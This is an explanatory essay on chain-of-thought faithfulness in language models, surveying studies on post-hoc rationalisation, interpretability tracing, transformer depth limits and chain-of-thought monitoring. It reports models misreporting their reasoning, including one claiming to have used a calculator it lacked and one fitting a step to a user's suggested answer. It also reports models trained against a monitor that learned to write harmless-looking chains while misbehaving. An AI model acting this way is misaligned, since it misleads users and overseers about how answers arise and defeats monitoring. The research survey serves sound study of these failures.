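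The obvious explanation is that the model is biased towards "no" and then produces an argument for it. Arcuschin and colleagues admit they can't exclude another explanation, that the wording may affect which facts the model retrieves, and those facts then lead to the answer. In that case the steps would be unreliable but not post-hoc. Two findings favour the first explanation. The model sometimes kept the same facts and changed only the argument, and a probe could partly detect the bias before the model began writing the steps.

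The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but the test detects only contradictions. A model that reached consistent answers by a method its steps didn't mention would pass. The same study found a different failure on hard mathematics problems, where models sometimes used an illogical step to jump to a correct answer and presented the answer as proved. The same model would classify that step as illogical when asked about it separately.

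### Tracing the calculation

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for more direct evidence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, whose units each respond to something recognizable, such as the number 5. They then mapped which units had contributed to a particular token and suppressed some of them to test the map. Three of the chains of thought they examined show that the model can produce similar text in different ways.

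In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The map showed it working out the square root of 64, as it wrote in its steps.

In another case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote in its chain of thought that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the map showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers thought the model was guessing.

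The third chain involved the same cosine, which the last step multiplied by 5, but this time the user said he had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine, so that the chain would arrive at 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain ended at the new one. Suppressing the units involved in dividing 4 by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the answer.

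The cosine chain shows how an unfaithful step could pass a test of dependence. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have multiplied 0.6 by 5 and answered 3. The answer would then depend on the step, even though the step came from the answer in the original chain.

This kind of tracing produces incomplete maps, so the researchers couldn't rule out a hidden calculation behind the guessed cosine. They also couldn't explain why the model used the user's suggestion, and they chose artificial examples in which they had a good idea of what they would find. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, consider tracing more conclusive than behavioural tests but too laborious for more than a few cases.

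### Why long problems need written steps

So far, most of the steps that seemed not to affect the answer came from problems a model could probably solve without them. Longer problems are different because of how the network is built. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above it. A result from the top of the stack gets back to the bottom only when the model writes a token and reads it as input.

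A network might be asked for the final order of five cups in a row after 1,000 swaps, each of which acts on the arrangement the previous one left. It can combine some swaps in parallel, but its number of layers limits how many operations it can do one after another, so it will fail if there are enough swaps. If it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to work out one new arrangement at a time.

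*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that, without written steps, the network's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, and that writing T steps raises this limit to T. The claim that some problems need this many operations in sequence rests on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The number of steps also matters. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, transformers can recognize every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could check in a single reading, which is enough to solve the cups problem. With no limit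 on the steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs use the written tokens to keep track of the machine's state and the symbols on its tape. The tokens serve the same purpose as the notes that Turing's human computer leaves.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates the limit for real models by counting the longest sequence of basic operations, such as adding two numbers, between one token and the next. The upper bound is 4,490 operations for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which is only 2.6 times as high for a model with about 27 times as many weights. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that a similar measure has grown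 slowly in open models over recent years. Designs that pass hidden states forward instead of written tokens could make these sequences much longer.

These results concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. They also don't require the tokens to be readable or true. A code that recorded the position of the cups would work as well as English. And a few thousand operations are probably plenty for 47 × 36, so a model that writes out the steps may not need to.

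### Does dependence rise with difficulty?

If written steps matter most on problems a model can't solve without them, errors in the steps should do more damage on harder problems. Jia and Mu tested this on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They took more than 7,000 chains of steps that had led to correct answers, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

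| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The arithmetic chains contained altered numbers, while the others contained false statements, so the researchers also compared tasks using the same kind of error. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder set of arithmetic problems, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty. The kind of error may matter more than they suggest, since false statements led to wrong answers in no more than about a quarter of cases on three computational tasks, including the harder arithmetic. The pattern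 also appeared in a Llama model. It was weaker in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, where fewer errors led to wrong answers.

Together with Boppana and colleagues' science questions and Lanham and colleagues' sums, this is good evidence that dependence rises with difficulty. It's less clear that limited depth is the reason. Among the exam subjects, altered steps did the most damage on "global facts", where they led to wrong answers in 53.7% of cases, compared with 7.5% for high-school psychology. Questions about facts don't usually need a long calculation. A model that doesn't know a fact may be easy to sway, especially as some of the planted steps included a confidently worded wrong answer. Its answer could then change even if it hadn't been using the steps to work anything out.

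### A necessary step may not be a reason

Suppose a model passes the tests as well as anyone could hope, so that changing 282 to 272 in its working for 47 × 36 changes the total from 1692 to 1682. This would show that the total depends on the products as addition requires. By the causal test for computation, the model, unlike the decorator, would be calculating the sum through its written lines, but a calculator passes that test too.

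Dependence alone shows even less. The swapped traces in the maze experiments may have been necessary for the small network's success, but a search through one maze can't be a reason for choosing a path through another. This is like Wilt's case, in which a belief about lettuce caused a belief about football. A step is a reason only if it contributes through its content, so researchers should alter that content and check whether the answer changes in the direction the new content supports.

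Philosophers disagree about what else a reason requires. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum look for a built-in logical rule. A changed answer doesn't reveal one, but tests across many contents, combined with changes to the network's internal states, could provide evidence of it. None of the tests shows that a model accepts anything, which Wright's account requires, let alone that it takes the products to support the total, which Boghossian's requires.

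On McHugh and Way's account, a person who treats a line as a reason stops relying on it once she sees that it is wrong. If the pupil came back and found 1510 where she had written 1410, we would expect her to change it back, and this wouldn't show that she had ignored her working. The calculator would add whatever number was there. So when GPT-OSS-20B doesn't follow an altered digit, it scores badly on a simple test of dependence even though it is doing what a reasoner should do.

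The model might also reject the altered line because it already has the total and the line leads to a different one, as the pupil with a friend's answer might. Three-digit sums are too easy to separate these explanations. A better test would use a problem too long for the model to solve without writing steps, and would plant the error early, before the result could be detected in the model's hidden states or in an answer it was forced to give at that point. If the model then corrected the line, it couldn't be relying on an answer it already had, so it would have to be checking whether the line followed from the ones before it.

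## What can a reader conclude from a chain of thought?

Most readers of a chain of thought can't change a line and see whether the answer changes. They have only the text, and how much they can conclude from it depends on what they want to use it for.

A reader can use a chain of thought as a proof. For example, a reader can check the three lines for 47 × 36 regardless of who or what wrote them. *State over Tokens* uses the word "rationalization" for steps that lead to an answer and let a reader verify it, and a rationalization in this sense can be perfectly good.

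A reader can also use a chain of thought as a record of how the answer arose. A doctor whose software recommends an operation may want to know whether the recommendation came from the scan or from a colleague's note in the file. She can't learn this from medically correct steps unless they are also faithful to how the software reached its recommendation.

People also treat the text as evidence that the model reasoned, which requires an account of reasoning as well. Suppose the pupil works out 47 × 36 in her head as 50 × 36 − 3 × 36, or 1800 − 108, and then writes the three usual lines because her teacher prefers that method. Her lines are a sound proof of the answer but a false record of how she found it, yet she certainly reasoned. A calculator could carry out the same steps as she did and print a true record of them without reasoning, at least on accounts that require attitudes or a regulating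 aim.

The name "chain of thought" doesn't show whether the text is reasoning either. According to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did.

### How much do good steps prove?

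Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model got 1692 from the steps it wrote, or reached it some other way and wrote steps to fit. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate how much different kinds of evidence should change her mind.

She starts at even odds, and she sees that the steps are fluent and valid. If the steps produced the answer, the probability of their looking this good might be 0.9. But a model that wrote them to fit the answer would usually make them look good too, so that probability might be 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the steps produced the answer is now

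(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The steps have barely changed her mind. If the model wrote even better, so that the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.95, she would reach only 51%. As models get better at writing convincing steps for any answer, such steps become weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

Now suppose a researcher changes 282 to 292 and the model answers 1702, which is the sum of 1410 and 292. This result might have a probability of 0.9 if the model relies on its steps and 0.2 if it doesn't. The reader's probability then rises to

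(0.53 × 0.9) / (0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.2) ≈ 0.84.

If the answer had stayed at 1692, the same figures would have lowered her probability to about 12%. That would be too low for a model that tends to repair planted errors, as GPT-OSS-20B did. If a model that relied on its steps would correct the line and keep 1692 half the time, an unchanged answer would lower her probability only to about 41%.

A reader's initial estimate of how likely it is that the model used its written steps to reach the answer should also depend on the task. A model may well be able to multiply 47 by 36 without writing anything. But it could hardly work out the final order of five cups after 1,000 swaps reliably without writing something useful along the way, so an initial estimate of 50% would be much too low for that task.

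### Notes for the next step

Text can be necessary for an answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* explains this with a thought experiment about someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she came in. Before each reset, she can read the board and add one word. A visitor could easily misread what she wrote, because she would write down results she needed later but not most of the thinking behind them, and she might use abbreviations that only she understood.

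A language model works out each new token from the text so far. It may keep some earlier calculations to save time, but it could work them out again from that text. *State over Tokens* therefore describes the text as the stored state of a computation. This state only has to contain what the next step needs, so it doesn't have to describe the steps that came before.

The Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in many counting problems, show the difference. They begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from all the earlier ones:

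42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but someone who saw only the sequence couldn't tell how the program had used them. Another program could get 42 from 14 alone, by calculating 14 × 18 / 6, and write the same sequence. A third could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, subtracting 10 from each number before using it and adding 10 to each result. Its numbers would look wrong to a reader even though its calculations were correct.

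The last program shows that a model could use its words in a private sense, but not that any model does. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test is evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, at least in one older model. *State over Tokens* itself suggests that training on human writing may encourage models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. Its general claim that the tokens are not a faithful explanation therefore seems too strong. Some chains may describe part of the process fairly accurately, even if they leave out most of it.

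### Can people see which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers could tell which sentences in a chain of thought had influenced later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time from the chains, and had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence. If the target's meaning clearly changed, they concluded that it had depended on the removed sentence. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain the difference.

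Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they read a chain of thought up to a target sentence and had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model would write instead.

The participants averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. Those with a background in science or mathematics did no better, and neither did those who took longer. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's chains but worse than guessing on Qwen3's, at 20.9%.

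One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although an earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint seems the obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began, "So first, maybe I should find".

Levy and colleagues conclude that readers construct a shared but false story about how the model works. Their results are good evidence that people can't predict what will change a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence that people misunderstand what the answer depends on. The length of a sprint was also in the question, so the model still had that information after one mention of it was removed. A model can also start its next sentence differently and still reach the same answer. Similarly, if someone deleted "let me break this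 down" from a pupil's notes, she might continue in different words but do the same multiplication.

The problems were also easy enough that both models solved every one. Readers might do better on harder problems, where models tend to depend more on what they have written.

### Are chains of thought explanations?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat a chain as an explanation of a model's answer without testing it. They first published the argument in July 2025 and revised it in November 2026. In the revised version, a faithful explanation must meet four conditions:

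- its steps make a difference to the answer (causal relevance);
- the answer depends on the reasoning given and not on some other, hidden reason (causal dependence);
- it includes all the critical causes (completeness);
- its steps meet the proper standards of reasoning (soundness).

Barez and colleagues judge chains that fail these conditions differently, depending on how they fail. They consider chains that rationalize a bias the worst and call them actively misleading. For example, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the position. Barez and colleagues consider a chain partially useful if the model corrects a mistake in it without saying so, because the answer is right even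 though the written steps aren't.

They are more lenient about chains that leave out a shortcut, which they regard as incomplete but not false. Their example is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked afterward how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying. Because it gave this description after answering, the example is weaker evidence about steps that a model writes before answering.

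Barez and colleagues think such gaps may persist in larger models. A network does many calculations at once, while a text can follow only one line of thought. The network may also have several routes to the same answer, so blocking one doesn't change the answer.

Their argument is strong against anyone who takes a chain of thought at face value as a record of the model's reasoning. But the soundness condition doesn't belong with the other three. They accept that a model can reason incorrectly, and a faithful record would then have to include the mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry a digit and writes down exactly what she did has recorded her calculation accurately, even though it is wrong. Soundness matters if someone wants to use her steps as a proof.

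To find out how often researchers trust chains of thought too much, Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify extracts from 1,000 papers about them. In 217 papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, the method or a safety claim relied on the chain as an account of what the model was doing internally. In the first version of their paper, they counted 244 papers that treated chains as a way to interpret models. Their count for papers on autonomous systems changed from 17 of 27 in that version to 14 of 37 in the later one, so the exact shares depend heavily on how they classified the papers. Both versions suggest that the practice is common.

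People also give false accounts of their own reasoning, but Barez and colleagues give three reasons why it is fair to expect more of machines. In important matters, we can check what people say against documents and other evidence. Researchers can inspect a network in ways that would be impossible or wrong with a person. And training can teach a model to separate what it writes from what it does. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whom they cite, found that when the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain, models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving. A harmless-looking chain from a model trained this way is therefore poor evidence that the model behaves harmlessly.

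### What an incomplete chain can still show

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that much of the evidence shows only that chains are incomplete, not that they are unfaithful. In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" and count the chain as unfaithful if the model switches to A without mentioning the hint. At least 80% of such chains from three small models failed this test. But a chain that omits one influence on the answer may still describe others correctly.

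To find out whether these chains affected the answers, Zaman and Srivastava separated two effects of the hint. Let c be the chain the model writes without the hint, c_h the chain it writes with the hint, and p the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(hint, c) − p(no hint, c)  
indirect effect = p(no hint, c_h) − p(no hint, c).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 10% with neither the hint nor the chain written under the hint's influence. Adding only the hint raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Adding only that chain raises it to 45%, an indirect effect of 35 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the chains influenced the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

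A chain of thought can affect the answer and still mislead the reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku's may have done both when the model chose a value for a cosine by working backwards from the answer a user had suggested.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 chains nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that single chains are often merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor in only 15% of its chains would do so at least once in 16 chains about 93% of the time, and a reader usually sees just one. When the hint was less conspicuous, such as a black square beside the suggested option, sampling more chains hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning it.

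The most encouraging results come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR accepts that people can't take everything in a chain at face value, but asks whether it contains enough information to monitor a model. METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve on their own, along with clues to the answers. Some of the clues had to be worked out. For one, the model had to solve a brainteaser in an email and add 4 to the result.

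Of 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing steps, METR found only three in which the model plausibly both failed to mention the clue and left out the main steps of working it out. This standard is lenient, because a model could pass by claiming that it saw the numbers in a dream, as long as it then showed the calculation. Under a stricter standard that required acknowledging the clue, models were unreliable even with complicated clues.

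METR also had another model read the chains, without seeing the clues, and decide whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the cases and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the others. Even at these rates, about four in five alarms would be false if only one answer in 100 used a clue. METR's unusual prompt, which was meant to make the models rely on the clues, may also have made them mention the clues more often.

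Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using chains for monitoring, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A safety team looking for signs of sabotage can tolerate many omissions if the chains usually reveal the plan. But a patient who asks why a program recommended surgery needs to know the real reasons, and a chain that leaves out the decisive one could harm her.

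### When the published chain is a summary

People who build these models also differ on how far to trust the text. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine quoted Pavel Izmailov, who works for Anthropic and New York University and was on Anthropic's first reasoning-model team. He doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful chains. OpenAI's Bubeck, by contrast, was happy to point people to his company's published chain. Tal Linzen, of Google and New York University, said he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. These were individual opinions, not company policies.

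That chain was a rewritten summary, and users of the best-known models usually can't see anything closer to the original. A summary can still serve as a proof, because a reader can check its steps like any others, but it is a much poorer record of the original steps. The summarizer may remove a false start, correct a slip or add a missing step, so tidy, valid steps are almost equally likely to appear whether or not the original steps produced the answer. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.89, a reader who thought it 50% likely that the original steps produced the answer would raise that estimate only to 50.3% after seeing such a summary.

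Small details of wording are also weaker evidence in a summary. Boppana and colleagues found that a "wait" in a raw chain can be a sign of real uncertainty. If a summary contains no "wait", the summarizer may just have left it out.

The reader can't run the stronger test either. Changing 282 to 292 in a summary can't affect the answer, because the model didn't use the summary to produce it. She can still change the question, as Harding and Sharadin suggest, but right answers to 47 × 37 and 48 × 36 would be evidence only that the model can multiply, not that it used the steps she can see.
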